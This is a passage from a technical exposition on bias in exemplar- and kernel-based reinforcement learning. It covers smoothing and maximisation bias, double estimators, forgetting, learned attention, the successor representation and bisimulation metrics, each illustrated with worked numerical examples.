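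The correction also removes much of the protection against noise that averaging provides. In the earlier example with exemplars at states 0, 1 and 3, suppose the targets are single returns with a variance of 16. After the correction, the estimates at the three exemplars again have a variance of 16. At state 1.5, the variance rises from 6.7 for the plain average of returns to 11.7 for the corrected one.

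Close exemplars with different targets need extreme stored values. Suppose two exemplars are 0.1 apart, on either side of a cliff, with targets of 0 and 10. Each gets 52.5% of the weight at its own state and 47.5% at the other, so the stored values have to be about −95 and 105 for the averages to match the targets. With the standard rule and a learning rate of 0.5, removing 90% of the error in the difference between them takes more than 1,500 visits to each state. If the agent then deletes the first exemplar, its estimate on both sides of the cliff rises to about 105.

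The correction can't give the two hotel corridors different values, because identical states always have identical averages. It also doesn't make estimates follow a trend beyond the last exemplar, where the average levels off. Between exemplars, the estimate still depends on the similarity function. For example, the estimate halfway between the two sides of the cliff is 5 both before and after the correction.

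## How bootstrapping, maximisation and old data add to the error

Smoothing bias arises even when every exemplar stores the true value of its state. Most agents lack true values and compute targets from their own estimates. They also assume that the action with the highest estimated value is as good as its estimate, and they keep values learned under an earlier policy or environment. These practices add to the errors of ordinary regression.

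### How smoothing errors build up

Suppose state A gives no reward and leads back to itself, so its true value is 0. In state B the agent receives a reward of 10 and the episode ends, so B's true value is 10. Each state has 99% of the weight in its own average and 1% in the other's. If the agent averaged the true values once, its estimates would be 0.1 for A and 9.9 for B, each wrong by 0.1.

An agent that bootstraps averages again on every pass. Its target for A is the discounted estimate for A, which already contains some of B's value, and the next average adds more. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the estimate $v$ for A settles where

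$$v = 0.99 \times 0.99\,v + 0.01 \times 10$$

which gives 5.03, an error fifty times as large as before. This is the correct value in Gordon's altered environment, where the agent slips from A to B with a probability of 1% at each step. In the real environment it never gets out.

The error can't grow without limit, as Wang proves for the values that Q-Measure-Learning converges to. The proof works for any averager. Let $\mathcal{T}$ be the Bellman update and $\mathcal{K}$ the averaging step. The true values satisfy $Q^* = \mathcal{T}Q^*$, and the learned ones satisfy $\hat q = \mathcal{K}\mathcal{T}\hat q$. Adding and subtracting $\mathcal{K}Q^*$ gives

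$$Q^* - \hat q = \big(Q^* - \mathcal{K}Q^*\big) + \mathcal{K}\big(\mathcal{T}Q^* - \mathcal{T}\hat q\big)$$

The first bracket is the error from averaging the true values once. Call its largest size $\varepsilon$. The Bellman update shrinks the largest gap between $Q^*$ and $\hat q$ by a factor of $\gamma$, and averaging can't widen it again, so the second term is at most $\gamma$ times that gap. The largest gap is therefore at most $\varepsilon$ plus $\gamma$ times itself, and so

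$$\max|Q^* - \hat q| \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

With a smoothing error of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the bound is 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, it is 1, and the actual error at A is 0.92.

The bound is nearly exact when the agent stays long in states whose smoothing errors have the same sign. If B were worth 1,000 and had 0.01% of the weight in A's average, the smoothing error would still be 0.1, but the estimate for A would be 9.90.

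The bound is loose if the agent passes through peaks and valleys whose errors cancel, or if episodes are short. When every path in the altered environment ends within five steps, at most five errors can add up, and the bound falls from 10 to 0.49. The bound also applies to the largest error in any state, and errors in other states can be much smaller. In the example with $\gamma = 0.99$, the error at B is 0.05.

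### The bound in terms of bandwidth

To use the bound, a designer needs to know $\varepsilon$, which depends on the unknown true values. Wang replaces it with an assumption about how fast values change. If the values of two state-action pairs at distance $D$ differ by at most $L D^{\beta}$, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1, then $\varepsilon$ is at most $L\,\xi(h)$. Here $\xi(h)$ is the similarity-weighted average of $D^\beta$ over the pairs the agent visits, taken at the point where this average is largest. For a Gaussian kernel with a small enough bandwidth $h$, and continuous states and actions with $d$ dimensions in total, Wang shows that

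$$\xi(h) \le \frac{2}{v}\cdot\frac{p_{\max}}{p_{\min}}\,\big(\sqrt{d}\,h\big)^{\beta}$$

The ratio $p_{\max}/p_{\min}$ compares how densely the agent visits the most and least familiar regions. The number $v$ is the smallest fraction of a small ball that can lie inside the space when its centre is in the space. For a square, $v$ is a quarter, because only a quarter of a ball centred on a corner lies inside.

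Halving the bandwidth halves the limit when $\beta = 1$, but reduces it by only 29% when $\beta = 0.5$, which allows values to change very steeply over short distances. At a cliff, the assumption fails. The formula also requires the agent to visit every region, since the limit becomes infinite if $p_{\min}$ is zero.

The constants are too large for the formula to predict actual errors. Suppose the agent visits a unit square evenly, with $h = 0.1$, $L = 10$, $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. The formula gives an error bound of 113, although no two true values on the square can differ by more than about 14. Computing the average distance directly gives $\xi = 0.125$ and a bound of 12.5, which is better but still weak.

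For a finite set of actions, Wang's kernel treats any two different actions as one unit apart, and the bound includes an extra term for generalising between them. This term contains the factor $e^{-1/(2h^2)}$, which is 0.61 for a bandwidth of 1 and 0.0003 for a bandwidth of 0.25. A wide kernel therefore lets the results of one action affect the estimate for another.

Wang regards the remaining error in the inventory experiment as consistent with smoothing. That may be right, but smoothing error should shrink as the bandwidth narrows, and the results were similar over a fourfold range of bandwidths.

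### Why the bias is larger than in regression

Ormoneit and Sen found that every reinforcement learning method of estimating values, parametric or not, is subject to bias, and that this bias is typically larger than in a comparable regression problem. They found this by studying the distribution of their kernel estimates, which approaches a Gaussian process as data accumulate.

States A and B show one way the difference can arise. If the agent stored complete returns of 0 and 10 and took their similarity-weighted average, this would be ordinary regression, and the estimate for A would be 0.1. Bootstrapping with the same exemplars and similarity function gives 5.03.

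Some bias appears even without smoothing. Mannor et al. (2004), in *Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation*, analyse agents that estimate transition probabilities from data and then compute values from them. Suppose a state gives a reward of 1 on each visit, and the agent stays there with probability $p$; otherwise the episode ends. The state's value is $1/(1-\gamma p)$, which is 1.82 for $p = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$.

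After two visits, the agent's estimate of $p$ is 0, 0.5 or 1, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. This estimate is right on average, but the corresponding values are 1, 1.82 and 10, and their probability-weighted average is 3.66, twice the true value. The value rises more and more steeply with $p$, so an overestimate of $p$ raises it more than an equal underestimate lowers it. Unlike smoothing bias at a fixed bandwidth, this error disappears with more data, and after 100 visits it is about 0.01.

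### The maximum over actions

Choosing the best action introduces another bias. Suppose that two actions are both worth 0 and that the agent's estimates for them, $X$ and $Y$, have independent normal errors with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the distance between them, so

$$E[\max(X,Y)] = \tfrac12 E[X+Y] + \tfrac12 E|X-Y| = 0 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 0.56$$

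Each estimate is right on average, but the agent takes whichever is higher. With ten equally good actions, the expected maximum is 1.54. The bias is much smaller when one action is clearly better. If the second action were worth −2, the expected maximum would be 0.05.

Q-learning and kernel-based reinforcement learning use this maximum in the targets for earlier states. If the agent faces the same choice at every step of a long path, with fresh errors each time, the overestimates add up to $0.56/(1-\gamma)$, or 5.6 for $\gamma = 0.9$.

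Averaging over exemplars reduces this bias because it reduces the noise. If each estimate is an average over four exemplars with independent errors, the standard deviation halves, and so does the expected maximum, to 0.28. A wider similarity function can therefore reduce maximisation bias while increasing smoothing bias, so the total error may rise or fall.

Another approach is to use a double estimator. The agent keeps two independent sets of estimates, picks the action that looks best in one, and takes that action's value from the other. Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt introduced in 2010, is based on this idea. In the example with two equally good actions, the second estimate is independent of the luck that decided the choice, so its expected value is 0, which is correct.

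When the actions differ in value, the agent sometimes picks the worse one, which makes the estimate too low on average. For actions worth 0 and −2, it picks the worse one 8% of the time, and the expected estimate is −0.16. The plain maximum has a smaller error here, 0.05.

### Storing the best return

Some episodic methods take a maximum over time as well. When the agent revisits a stored state and action, it keeps the higher of the old return and the new one. *Memory-Driven Self-Improvement for Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Yan, Ou and colleagues, 2025) still uses this rule for an agent based on a language model.

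The rule badly overestimates a state's value when returns depend on luck. A state that pays 10 or 0 with equal chance is worth 5. After five visits, the stored value is 10 unless all five returns were 0, so it is 10 with probability 31/32. The agent will then prefer this state to one that always pays 9. More visits make the overestimate more likely, whereas an ordinary average would approach 5.

Averaging over neighbours doesn't help either, because it cancels errors only when some estimates are too high and others too low. If the neighbouring states are equally random and the agent has visited each of them five times, nearly all of them also store 10, which is too high.

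In a deterministic task, the rule never overestimates a stored state's value under the best policy, because the agent can get the best return again by repeating the same actions. The best return can also be a much better guide than the average. Suppose every move in cliffworld is deterministic and the agent has passed through one cell twice. Once it went straight to the goal, for a return of 38.6, and once it stepped off the cliff, for −100. The average is −30.7, but an agent that remembers the good path can expect 38.6.

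This works only if the state description is complete. The two hotel corridors look identical to the delivery robot, so the outcome seems random to it even if the hotel is deterministic. The robot would store 10 for both corridors, although one is worth 0.

Continuous states almost never recur exactly, so the rule rarely applies. Each exemplar then keeps the single return it was stored with, and an average over neighbours no longer favours lucky returns or good decisions. Without the preference for good decisions, the rule's advantage in deterministic tasks is lost too.

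### Generalizable Episodic Memory

Hu, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Generalizable Episodic Memory for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried to carry this advantage over to continuous states. Their method, GEM, stores recorded trajectories and trains a neural network $Q$ to generalise between them, in place of a similarity-weighted average. It works backwards along each trajectory and computes the target

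$$R_t = r_t + \gamma \max\big(R_{t+1},\, Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big)$$

At each step, the agent keeps the higher of the best return it has found along the rest of the trajectory and the network's estimate, which draws on similar experiences elsewhere. In effect, it chooses how many recorded steps to follow before relying on the network. If a trajectory passes through a promising state and then goes wrong, the agent can follow it up to that state and use the network's estimate from there.

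Each possible number of steps gives a different noisy estimate, so taking the highest leads to overestimates, which then pass back along the trajectory. Hu and colleagues therefore use a double estimator, in which one network determines the best number of steps and the other supplies the value at the end of them. They prove that, if the networks' errors are independent and zero on average, the expected target is no higher than it would be with exact network values.

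This removes the effect of noise in the networks but not of luck in the recorded rewards, which both networks share. Suppose one state leads to the state that pays 10 or 0, and both networks correctly value that second state at 5. Ignoring discounting, the target for the first state is 10 after a lucky episode and 5 after an unlucky one, so it averages 7.5 instead of the correct 5.

Hu and colleagues account for this in their analysis of tabular GEM. They prove that the learned values converge to the optimal values in deterministic environments. In stochastic environments, the learned values lie between the optimal value and the highest return possible with luck. If these two limits never differ by more than $\mu$, the resulting policy loses at most $2\mu/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\mu = 0.1$, the loss is at most 2. In the example above, $\mu$ is 5, so the bound is 100, which is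 too large to be useful.

In practice the networks' errors are neither independent nor zero on average, so GEM has two further safeguards. It takes the lower of two networks' outputs for each of its two estimates, and its training penalises overestimates more than underestimates.

Hu and colleagues tested GEM on simulated robots learning to move, with a million training steps and five runs per task. GEM did better than three standard algorithms (DDPG, TD3 and SAC) on most tasks, and about as well as them on a hopping robot. It also beat self-imitation learning, which uses recorded returns directly and improved only slightly on TD3. On six Atari games, with three runs each, GEM outperformed several versions of deep Q-learning.

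Removing either the double estimator or the uneven penalty led to severe overestimation and much worse performance, especially with a humanoid robot, for which mistakes have serious consequences. To check whether GEM's gain came just from having four networks, Hu and colleagues tried an ordinary ensemble with the same amount of training per step. The ensemble helped little, so most of the gain seems to come from reducing overestimation.

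### Stale exemplars

A return that was accurate when the agent stored it can become wrong later. It reflects the policy the agent followed at the time, so returns from a poor early policy are too low once the agent has improved. It also reflects the environment at the time, which may have changed since. The exemplar still keeps its weight, because similarity depends on the agent's state and ignores the age of the return.

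Stored transitions are more reliable than stored returns after a change of policy, because the agent can recompute targets from them. But if the environment changes, for example when a door closes, an old transition through the door is as misleading as an old return. The best-return rule is particularly vulnerable, since it keeps a high return from before the door closed until the agent finds a higher one.

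Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *A Kernel-Based Approach to Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning in Metric Spaces*, make similarity depend on time. In one version of their algorithm, KeRNS, an observation at distance $D$ from $t$ episodes ago has the weight

$$w = \eta^{t}\,e^{-D^2/(2h^2)}$$

with $\eta$ slightly below 1. Another version ignores everything older than a fixed number of episodes.

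Suppose an agent visits a state once per episode, and the state's value jumps from 2 to 10 after 100 episodes. Ten episodes later, an average with equal weights is only 2.7, while the weighted average with $\eta = 0.9$ is 7.2. The weighted average is noisier, because it has the same variance as an equal-weight average of about 19 returns instead of 110. If each return has a variance of 16, the variance of the estimate is 0.84 instead of 0.15.

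The regret bound for KeRNS shows the same trade-off. Besides terms for noise, it contains three for bias:

$$W\Delta H + \frac{\eta^W}{1-\eta}KH^3 + LKHh$$

As in the earlier regret bounds, there are $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, and $\Delta$ measures the total change in rewards and transitions over the run. The first term covers changes within the last $W$ episodes, which the agent still remembers. The second covers the remaining influence of older data, and the third is smoothing bias. Forgetting old data faster reduces the first two terms but leaves less data for each estimate.

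Forgetting also affects exploration. KeRNS adds a bonus to the value of unfamiliar states, and the bonus grows as the total weight of nearby data falls. If the agent stays away from a region for long enough, the bonus draws it back to check whether anything has changed. A designer who knows that only one region can change could have the agent forget only the data from that region.

### When forgetting helps

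An agent may do better if it forgets, even in an environment that stays the same. *Forgetting Enhances Episodic Control With Structured Memories* (Yalnizyan-Carson and Richards, 2022) tested agents that searched for a reward of 10 in four mazes, each a 20 by 20 grid. All other cells gave −0.01. There were 5,000 episodes in all, and the agent started each one in a random place with up to 250 steps to find the reward.

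For each remembered state, the agent stored the most recent return from each of the four actions. To choose an action, it looked up the most similar state in memory and favoured the actions with higher returns there. This is an extreme form of similarity weighting, in which the nearest exemplar gets all the weight. When memory was full, the agent overwrote the least recently updated state.

The researchers varied the size of the memory and how the agent represented states. In the structured representations, nearby cells had similar descriptions. One used distance on the grid. Another, the successor representation, described each cell by how often an agent moving randomly from it would visit each of the other cells, which takes walls into account. In the unstructured representations, each cell had an arbitrary code unrelated to its neighbours' codes.

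When memory could hold every state, the choice of representation made no significant difference, because the agent could always find an exact match. Agents with structured representations did modestly better with less memory, and in most mazes they did best when it could hold 60–70% of the states. Any reduction in memory hurt agents with unstructured representations, and when they could store only a quarter of the states, they did little better than moving at random.

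When the agent forgets a state's returns, it has to use a neighbour's instead. This helps only if the neighbour's returns are a good guide, but they can be a better guide than the state's own. If the agent last passed through a cell 100 steps before finding the reward, the stored return is about 0.9 with the discount factor of 0.98 that Yalnizyan-Carson and Richards used. A neighbour from which the agent recently took a direct five-step path stores about 9.0. The two researchers found that moderate forgetting made the preferred actions in neighbouring cells more consistent and the paths to the reward shorter.

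Too much forgetting hurt performance even with structured representations. When memory could hold only a quarter of the states, performance fell in every maze except the open field, which has no walls. There, performance did not fall until memory shrank to 10%.

The benefit of forgetting also depended on which memories the agent lost. When it deleted states at random, more forgetting always worsened performance. Deleting the oldest entries tended to preserve cells near the reward and in narrow passages, which the agent crossed often, and to remove cells at the edges of the maze. This rule could therefore delete a state that the agent rarely visits but needs, such as an emergency exit.

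## Learning which states should count as similar

A narrower similarity function reduces smoothing bias but leaves fewer exemplars in each average. The agent can instead change which states count as similar, so that the average includes distant states with the same value and leaves out nearby ones with a different value. A designer who knows the task can specify such a similarity function. Otherwise the agent has to learn it from rewards, transitions between states, or its own value estimates.

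### Attention to dimensions

Jones and Cañas's model Q-ALCOVE has an attention weight $\alpha_i$ for each dimension of the state. The similarity of two states is

$$\text{sim}(s,s') = \Big(\prod_i \frac{\alpha_i}{2}\Big)\,e^{-\sum_i \alpha_i |s_i - s'_i|}$$

The product in front keeps the total similarity over the whole space at one. The estimate for action $a$ in state $s$ is the sum of the stored numbers $w(s',a)$, each multiplied by the similarity of $s'$ to $s$. After a TD error $\delta$, Jones and Cañas change each attention weight by gradient descent on the squared error, with a learning rate $\varepsilon$. Working out the derivative gives

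$$\Delta\alpha_i = \varepsilon\,\delta \sum_{s'} w(s',a)\,\text{sim}(s,s')\left(\frac{1}{\alpha_i} - |s_i - s'_i|\right)$$

The last bracket is positive for exemplars closer than $1/\alpha_i$ along dimension $i$ and negative for those further away, so more attention to a dimension raises the influence of close exemplars and lowers that of distant ones. Without the normalising product, the $1/\alpha_i$ would disappear. If all the stored numbers were also positive, an estimate that was too low would reduce attention to every dimension, whether or not the dimension mattered.

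Suppose a grid has one relevant and one irrelevant dimension, both attention weights are 0.4, so $1/\alpha_i$ is 2.5, and the agent's estimate for moving into the goal is too low. One exemplar is four steps away along the irrelevant dimension and stores 10, because the same move reaches the goal from there. Another is four steps away along the relevant dimension, on the far side of the goal, and stores −1. Both are equally similar to the current state. For the relevant dimension, the sum is proportional to 10 × 2.5 + (−1) × (2.5 − 4) = 26.5, so attention rises. For the irrelevant dimension, it is proportional to 10 × (2.5 − 4) + (−1) × 2.5 = −17.5, so attention falls.

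Jones and Cañas tested this on Directional Gridworld, the grid task described earlier, which has seven levels per dimension and one relevant dimension. They compared Q-ALCOVE with a version whose attention weights were fixed at 0.4. Q-ALCOVE learned faster, and its advantage grew rapidly with the number of dimensions. In the three-dimensional run they show in detail, attention to the relevant dimension rose and attention to the other two fell towards zero.

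The growing advantage makes sense because an agent that ignores the irrelevant dimensions can apply what it learns in one state to every state at the same level of the relevant dimension. Each level contains 49 states in three dimensions and 823,543 in eight.

The size of the advantage is less certain, because each learning curve averages only four runs and Jones and Cañas chose the fixed weight of 0.4 to suit the fixed model in three dimensions. A different weight might have helped that model in eight dimensions. The task also suits the method well, because only one dimension matters throughout the space. If position mattered in one room and speed in another, a single set of weights for the whole space would have to be a compromise. Jones and Cañas mention stimulus-dependent attention as a topic for further work.

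They also tested whether people learn attention this way when nobody tells them the right answer. In the "Spores" experiment, people saw a cartoon mushroom spore that varied on two dimensions and chose one of two ways to grow it. The spore grew into a mushroom of one of two colours, which they sold to a troll or a goblin for a reward. One colour was worth more than the other if sold to the right buyer, and one dimension of the spore better predicted which colour would grow.

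The only immediate feedback on the first choice was the colour of the mushroom, and people needed some idea of what each colour was worth to learn from it. Those who learned the first step also learned to attend to the more relevant dimension. Across all 150 participants, Q-ALCOVE fitted the choices reliably better than the version with fixed attention. The difference was significant for 55 individuals, compared with about eight expected by chance at the 5% level. For the other 95, the data don't clearly favour learned attention. The comparison also doesn't rule out other explanations of how people shifted their attention.

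### Similarity of structure

Attention weights can only stretch or shrink dimensions that the agent already has, so they cannot reveal some similarities between situations. In chess, for example, a piece forks two others when it attacks both at once. A knight that forks a rook and a king may be on a different part of the board from a queen that does the same, but both positions are good for the attacker for the same reason.

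Foster and Jones measure this kind of similarity by structural alignment, a theory of how people find analogies. As described earlier, the model keeps the best-scoring mapping between two situations. The score of a mapping $M$ from situation $S$ is

$$\Phi(M) = \beta \sum_{o} \text{sim}(o, M(o)) + \sum_{r} \text{sim}(r, M(r))\,\big[1 + n(r)\big]$$

where $o$ runs over the objects in $S$, $r$ runs over its relations, and $n(r)$ counts the objects in relation $r$ whose partners play the same role in the matching relation. The number $\beta$ sets how much the objects themselves matter.

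The best mapping between the two forks pairs the knight with the queen, the rook with the rook and the king with the king. Each of the two "attacks" relations scores 1 + 2 = 3. With $\beta = 1$, the rook and the king add 1 each, for a total of 8. If the queen attacked only the rook, the total would be 5. Similarity is $e^{\theta\Phi}$ for the best mapping, so with $\theta = 1$ the queen's fork counts $e^3 \approx 20$ times as much as the position without a fork.

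The model also learns the attention weight $u(E)$ that multiplies each exemplar's similarity. With $a(E)$ as the exemplar's activation, the first update from the starting weight of 1 is

$$\Delta u(E) = \alpha\,\delta\,a(E)\,\big(v(E) - \tilde V(S)\big)$$

In the earlier example, exemplars at states 0, 1 and 3 store the values 2, 4 and 10. The estimate at state 1.5 is 4.85, and the target is 6. With a learning rate of 0.5, the weights become 0.65, 0.72 and 1.63. The new weights alone would move the estimate to 6.00, but the model also updates the exemplar values at the same time, which brings the estimate to 6.22, slightly past the target.

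The rule can raise attention to an exemplar that is less accurate than the overall estimate, although Foster and Jones describe it as raising attention to exemplars that are individually more accurate. In the example, the exemplar that stores 10 is 4 away from the target, while the overall estimate is 1.15 away. This exemplar still gains attention because the estimate was too low and the exemplar's value is above it. Its larger weight also applies in every other state, so the estimate at state 0 rises from 2.80 to 3.18.

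Prediction errors also determine which schemas the model creates. After each move, it calculates what the TD error would have been without each exemplar. Without the exemplar at state 3, the estimate at 1.5 would have been 3.46 and the error 2.54 instead of 1.15. If an exemplar reduces the error by an unusually large amount, the model stores what that exemplar and the current state have in common as a schema. In the simulations, the threshold was six standard deviations above the average reduction.

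Foster and Jones tested the model on tic-tac-toe. They gave it the legal moves but not the definition of a win, and it received a reward of 1 for winning, −1 for losing and 0 for a draw. It played 50,000 training games against copies of itself. After every ten of these games, it played two against an ideal opponent and scored a point for each move that left it able to force a draw. They ran 64 copies of each of five versions of the model.

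| Version | What it adds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Featural | Compares boards square by square | Learned extremely slowly |
| Relational | Allows rotations and reflections | Better than featural |
| Unguided schemas | Makes schemas from random comparisons | No better than relational |
| Guided schemas | Makes schemas from comparisons that reduced the error | Better than relational |
| Guided schemas with attention | Learns a voting weight for each exemplar | Best |

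The guided and unguided versions made the same number of schemas, so the benefit of guidance came from choosing the right ones. A random comparison might yield a pattern such as an X in one corner and an empty square in another, which recurs often but does little to predict who will win. By contrast, one of the most heavily weighted schemas in the full model had an O in the centre, an O in a corner and an empty square in the opposite corner. It matches any board on which the opponent is about to complete that diagonal.

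Some of the best schemas still contained irrelevant details. One winning pattern included an unnecessary O, so boards without that O matched it less well than they should have. Foster and Jones expect that further training would remove such details.

The improvement from relational similarity depends heavily on knowledge that the designers supplied. There are 9! = 362,880 ways to match nine squares to nine squares, but the designers limited the model to the eight that rotate or reflect the board. Tic-tac-toe has 5,478 possible positions, but only 765 if rotated and reflected boards count as the same. The designers also gave the model the eight lines on which a player can win. The simulation shows that prediction errors can pick out useful combinations of given relations, but not how an agent could find the relations in a task that nobody had analysed.

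When an agent must learn values for actions in a game, it also has to translate the actions through the analogy's mapping. For example, a capture by the knight in one fork corresponds to a capture by the queen in the other. An agent that used the analogy only to measure similarity would look for a knight's move in the second position.

### Distance through the environment

An agent can also base similarity on how states lead to one another. The simplest measure is geodesic distance, the length of the shortest path between two states. Suppose four cells A, B, C and D form a square, with a wall between A and D, so the agent must pass through B and C to get from one to the other. A and D are one unit apart in a straight line but three steps apart along the shortest path. If similarity is $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the geodesic distance, the wall reduces their similarity from 0.37 to 0.05.

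The path length between two states is a good guide to how similar their values are if the agent can move in both directions between them and chooses well. From any state, it can walk to a neighbour and continue from there. If each step gives a reward of −1, $\gamma = 0.9$ and the neighbour is worth 50, then the state is worth at least −1 + 0.9 × 50 = 44. The argument fails at the edge of a cliff, where the agent can step off but not back. It also fails for an agent that moves at random, since it won't reliably walk to the better state.

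The successor representation takes the agent's behaviour into account. For two states $s$ and $s'$, it records how often the agent can expect to be in $s'$ if it starts in $s$, with later visits discounted:

$$M(s,s') = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t P(s_t = s' \mid s_0 = s)$$

Suppose the agent in the square tries each of the two directions along the path with equal probability, and stays where it is if it hits the wall. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the entries for A are 3.97 for A itself, 2.63 for B, 1.87 for C and 1.53 for D. D is the least similar to A even though it is physically closer to A than C is.

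The value of a state is the sum of these entries multiplied by the expected rewards $r(s')$ in each state:

$$V(s) = \sum_{s'} M(s,s')\,r(s')$$

If the agent gets a reward of 1 for every step it spends in D, the values of A, B, C and D are 1.53, 1.87, 2.63 and 3.97. *A neural network model combining the successor representation and actor-critic methods* gives a rule for learning from TD errors when the rewards are unknown. The rule replaces $r(s')$ with a weight $w(s')$ and changes each weight by $\alpha\,\delta\,M(s,s')$. This update has the same form as the one for an unnormalised exemplar sum, with $M$ as the similarity function.

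The exemplar values in this sum are single rewards, so a large difference between the values of two states causes no smoothing bias. If the agent instead stored the correct state values and averaged them, using $M$ divided by its row total of 10 as the weights, it would estimate 2.20 for A, whose correct value is 1.53, and 2.85 for D, whose correct value is 3.97. The successor representation gives exact values when used to sum rewards, but it has the same problems as any other kernel when used for smoothing.

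For this random walk, $M$ is also a positive-definite kernel. The agent is as likely to step from one cell to another as to step back, so the transition matrix is symmetric and its eigenvalues $\lambda$ lie between −1 and 1. The eigenvalues of $M$ are $1/(1-\gamma\lambda)$, which are all positive. With one-way moves, $M$ is no longer symmetric. If an agent can fall off a cliff but not climb back up, the top can have high similarity to the bottom while the bottom has none to the top.

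### A distance that limits differences in value

None of these measures takes reward into account when deciding which states are similar. Bisimulation metrics do. In computer science, two states are bisimilar if every action gives the same reward in both and leads to equivalent states with the same probabilities. Bisimilar states have the same optimal value, but the definition is too strict to be of much use with estimated probabilities, since a tiny difference in one of them makes two states count as completely different. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, replace the yes-or-no test with a distance. With rewards between 0 and 1, a natural version is

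$$d(s,s') = \max_a \Big[(1-\gamma)\,|r(s,a) - r(s',a)| + \gamma\,W_d\big(P(\cdot|s,a),\,P(\cdot|s',a)\big)\Big]$$

The term $W_d$ is the Kantorovich distance between the two distributions of next states. If each distribution is a pile of sand spread over the states, $W_d$ is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where moving a unit of sand from $x$ to $y$ takes $d(x,y)$ units of work. The distance $d$ therefore appears on both sides of the equation. An algorithm can start with all distances at zero and apply the right-hand side repeatedly until they settle.

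Suppose state $v$ gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and state $u$ gives no reward forever. States $s$ and $t$ also give no reward, but $s$ leads to $u$ or $v$ with equal probability, while $t$ leads to $v$ with a probability of 70% and to $u$ otherwise. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the distance between $u$ and $v$ is 1. Turning the next-state distribution of $s$ into that of $t$ means moving 20% of the probability from $u$ to $v$, so the distance between the distributions is 0.2 and the distance between $s$ and $t$ is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18.

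Ferns and colleagues prove that the optimal values of two states can't differ by more than this distance divided by $1-\gamma$. In the example, this limit is 1.8, which is exactly the difference between the two values, 4.5 and 6.3. The proof follows the Bellman equation. If the values of any two next states differ by no more than the limit for that pair, then moving probability from one to the other changes the expected value by at most the probability moved times that limit.

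This gives exemplar learners something they otherwise lack, which is a guarantee about smoothing bias. If every exemplar stores the true optimal value of its state, the error at $S$ is at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_E a(E)\,d(S,E)$$

An agent that gives weight only to exemplars at small bisimulation distances can't have a large bias. Ferns and colleagues suggest using the bisimulation metric to choose the stored examples for nearest-neighbour methods.

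Computing the distance requires the rewards and transition probabilities, and the time it takes grows slightly faster than the fourth power of the number of states. With ten times as many states, the computation takes more than 10,000 times as long. An agent with that much information could find the optimal values directly by value iteration, with far less computation. Ferns and colleagues also tried a simpler metric that was 100 to 10,000 times faster to compute. At high discount factors, however, a small increase in the tolerance for grouping states changed the result from no groups to a single group containing every state.

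The metric is more useful if the agent can learn an approximation of it or reuse it. *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (2012) extends it to continuous states. *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) extends it to pairs of states from two different environments and proves that the distance still bounds the difference between their optimal values. An agent could use this distance to decide which values to transfer from a simulator to a real robot.

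Another drawback is the maximum over actions. If two states differ only in what happens when the robot drives into a wall, they may be far apart even though no sensible policy does this. Castro, Kastner and colleagues (2023), in *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes*, study a distance called MICo that considers only the actions of the current policy. It also avoids the search for the cheapest way to move probability, by drawing the two next states $X'$ and $Y'$ independently:

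$$U(x,y) = |r_x - r_y| + \gamma\,E\big[U(X',Y')\big]$$

An agent can estimate this from samples, and $U(x,y)$ is never smaller than the difference between the states' values under the policy. But a state can be some distance from itself. In the example, two independent runs from $s$ end in different places half the time, so $U(s,s)$ is 4.5, the same as $U(s,t)$. When a neural network learns to place states according to MICo, the distances between its representations approximate a reduced version, which subtracts the average of the two self-distances:

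$$\Pi U(x,y) = U(x,y) - \tfrac12\big[U(x,x) + U(y,y)\big]$$

Castro and colleagues prove that this measure equals the squared distance between a positive-definite kernel's feature vectors. The kernel scores two states as similar if they have similar rewards now and later. A network can therefore represent the measure in ordinary Euclidean space, which isn't possible for every metric. If some distortion is allowed, the space can have far fewer dimensions than there are states.

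The reduced distance is no longer an upper bound on the difference in value. For $s$ and $t$, it is 4.5 − ½(4.5 + 3.78) = 0.36, while their values differ by 1.8. An agent that relied on it could average over the two states too freely. Castro and colleagues propose a corrected bound, which adds a term for how much the rewards of possible next states vary. The corrected bound here is 0.82, which is still too low, because the added term counts the difference in reward only on the first step after the paths separate, and in this example the difference lasts forever. Adding back the full self-distances gives a valid bound of 4.5, but this is the original MICo distance. Castro and colleagues found in their experiments that learning with the kernel version worked about as well as learning with MICo, so a similarity function can be useful in practice even without a tight guarantee.

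### When the policy or the reward changes

The measures differ in what they assume will stay the same.

| Similarity based on | Depends on the policy | Depends on the rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | No | No |
| Successor representation | Yes | No |
| Bisimulation metric | No | Yes |
| MICo distance | Yes | Yes |

*Reward Bases* points out the main advantage of the successor representation. If the rewards change, the agent can multiply the same matrix by the new rewards and get the correct values at once. In the square, if the reward moves from D to A, the randomly moving agent's values become 1.53 for D and 3.97 for A.

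These are the correct values for the policy that produced the matrix. Suppose the agent had learned to walk straight to D and stay there before the reward moved. This policy never visits A from D, so $M(D,A)$ is 0 and the agent calculates a value of 0 for D. An agent that turned round and walked to A would collect a return of 7.29. The agent cannot work this out from the old matrix and has to explore again before it can learn a better matrix.

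A bisimulation metric has the opposite weakness. Suppose two corridors are identical except that they lead to separate charging stations, each with a reward of 1. Corresponding states in the two corridors are at distance 0, so the agent can safely average over them. If one station breaks, the same averages will overestimate the value of the corridor to the broken station and underestimate the value of the other. The successor representation would have kept the corridors apart because they lead to different places, but the agent would have had to learn about each station separately.

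Attention weights also depend on the rewards. If the goal layer in Directional Gridworld were rotated to lie across a different dimension, Q-ALCOVE would at first average over the states it now needed to distinguish.

### Learning an embedding from values

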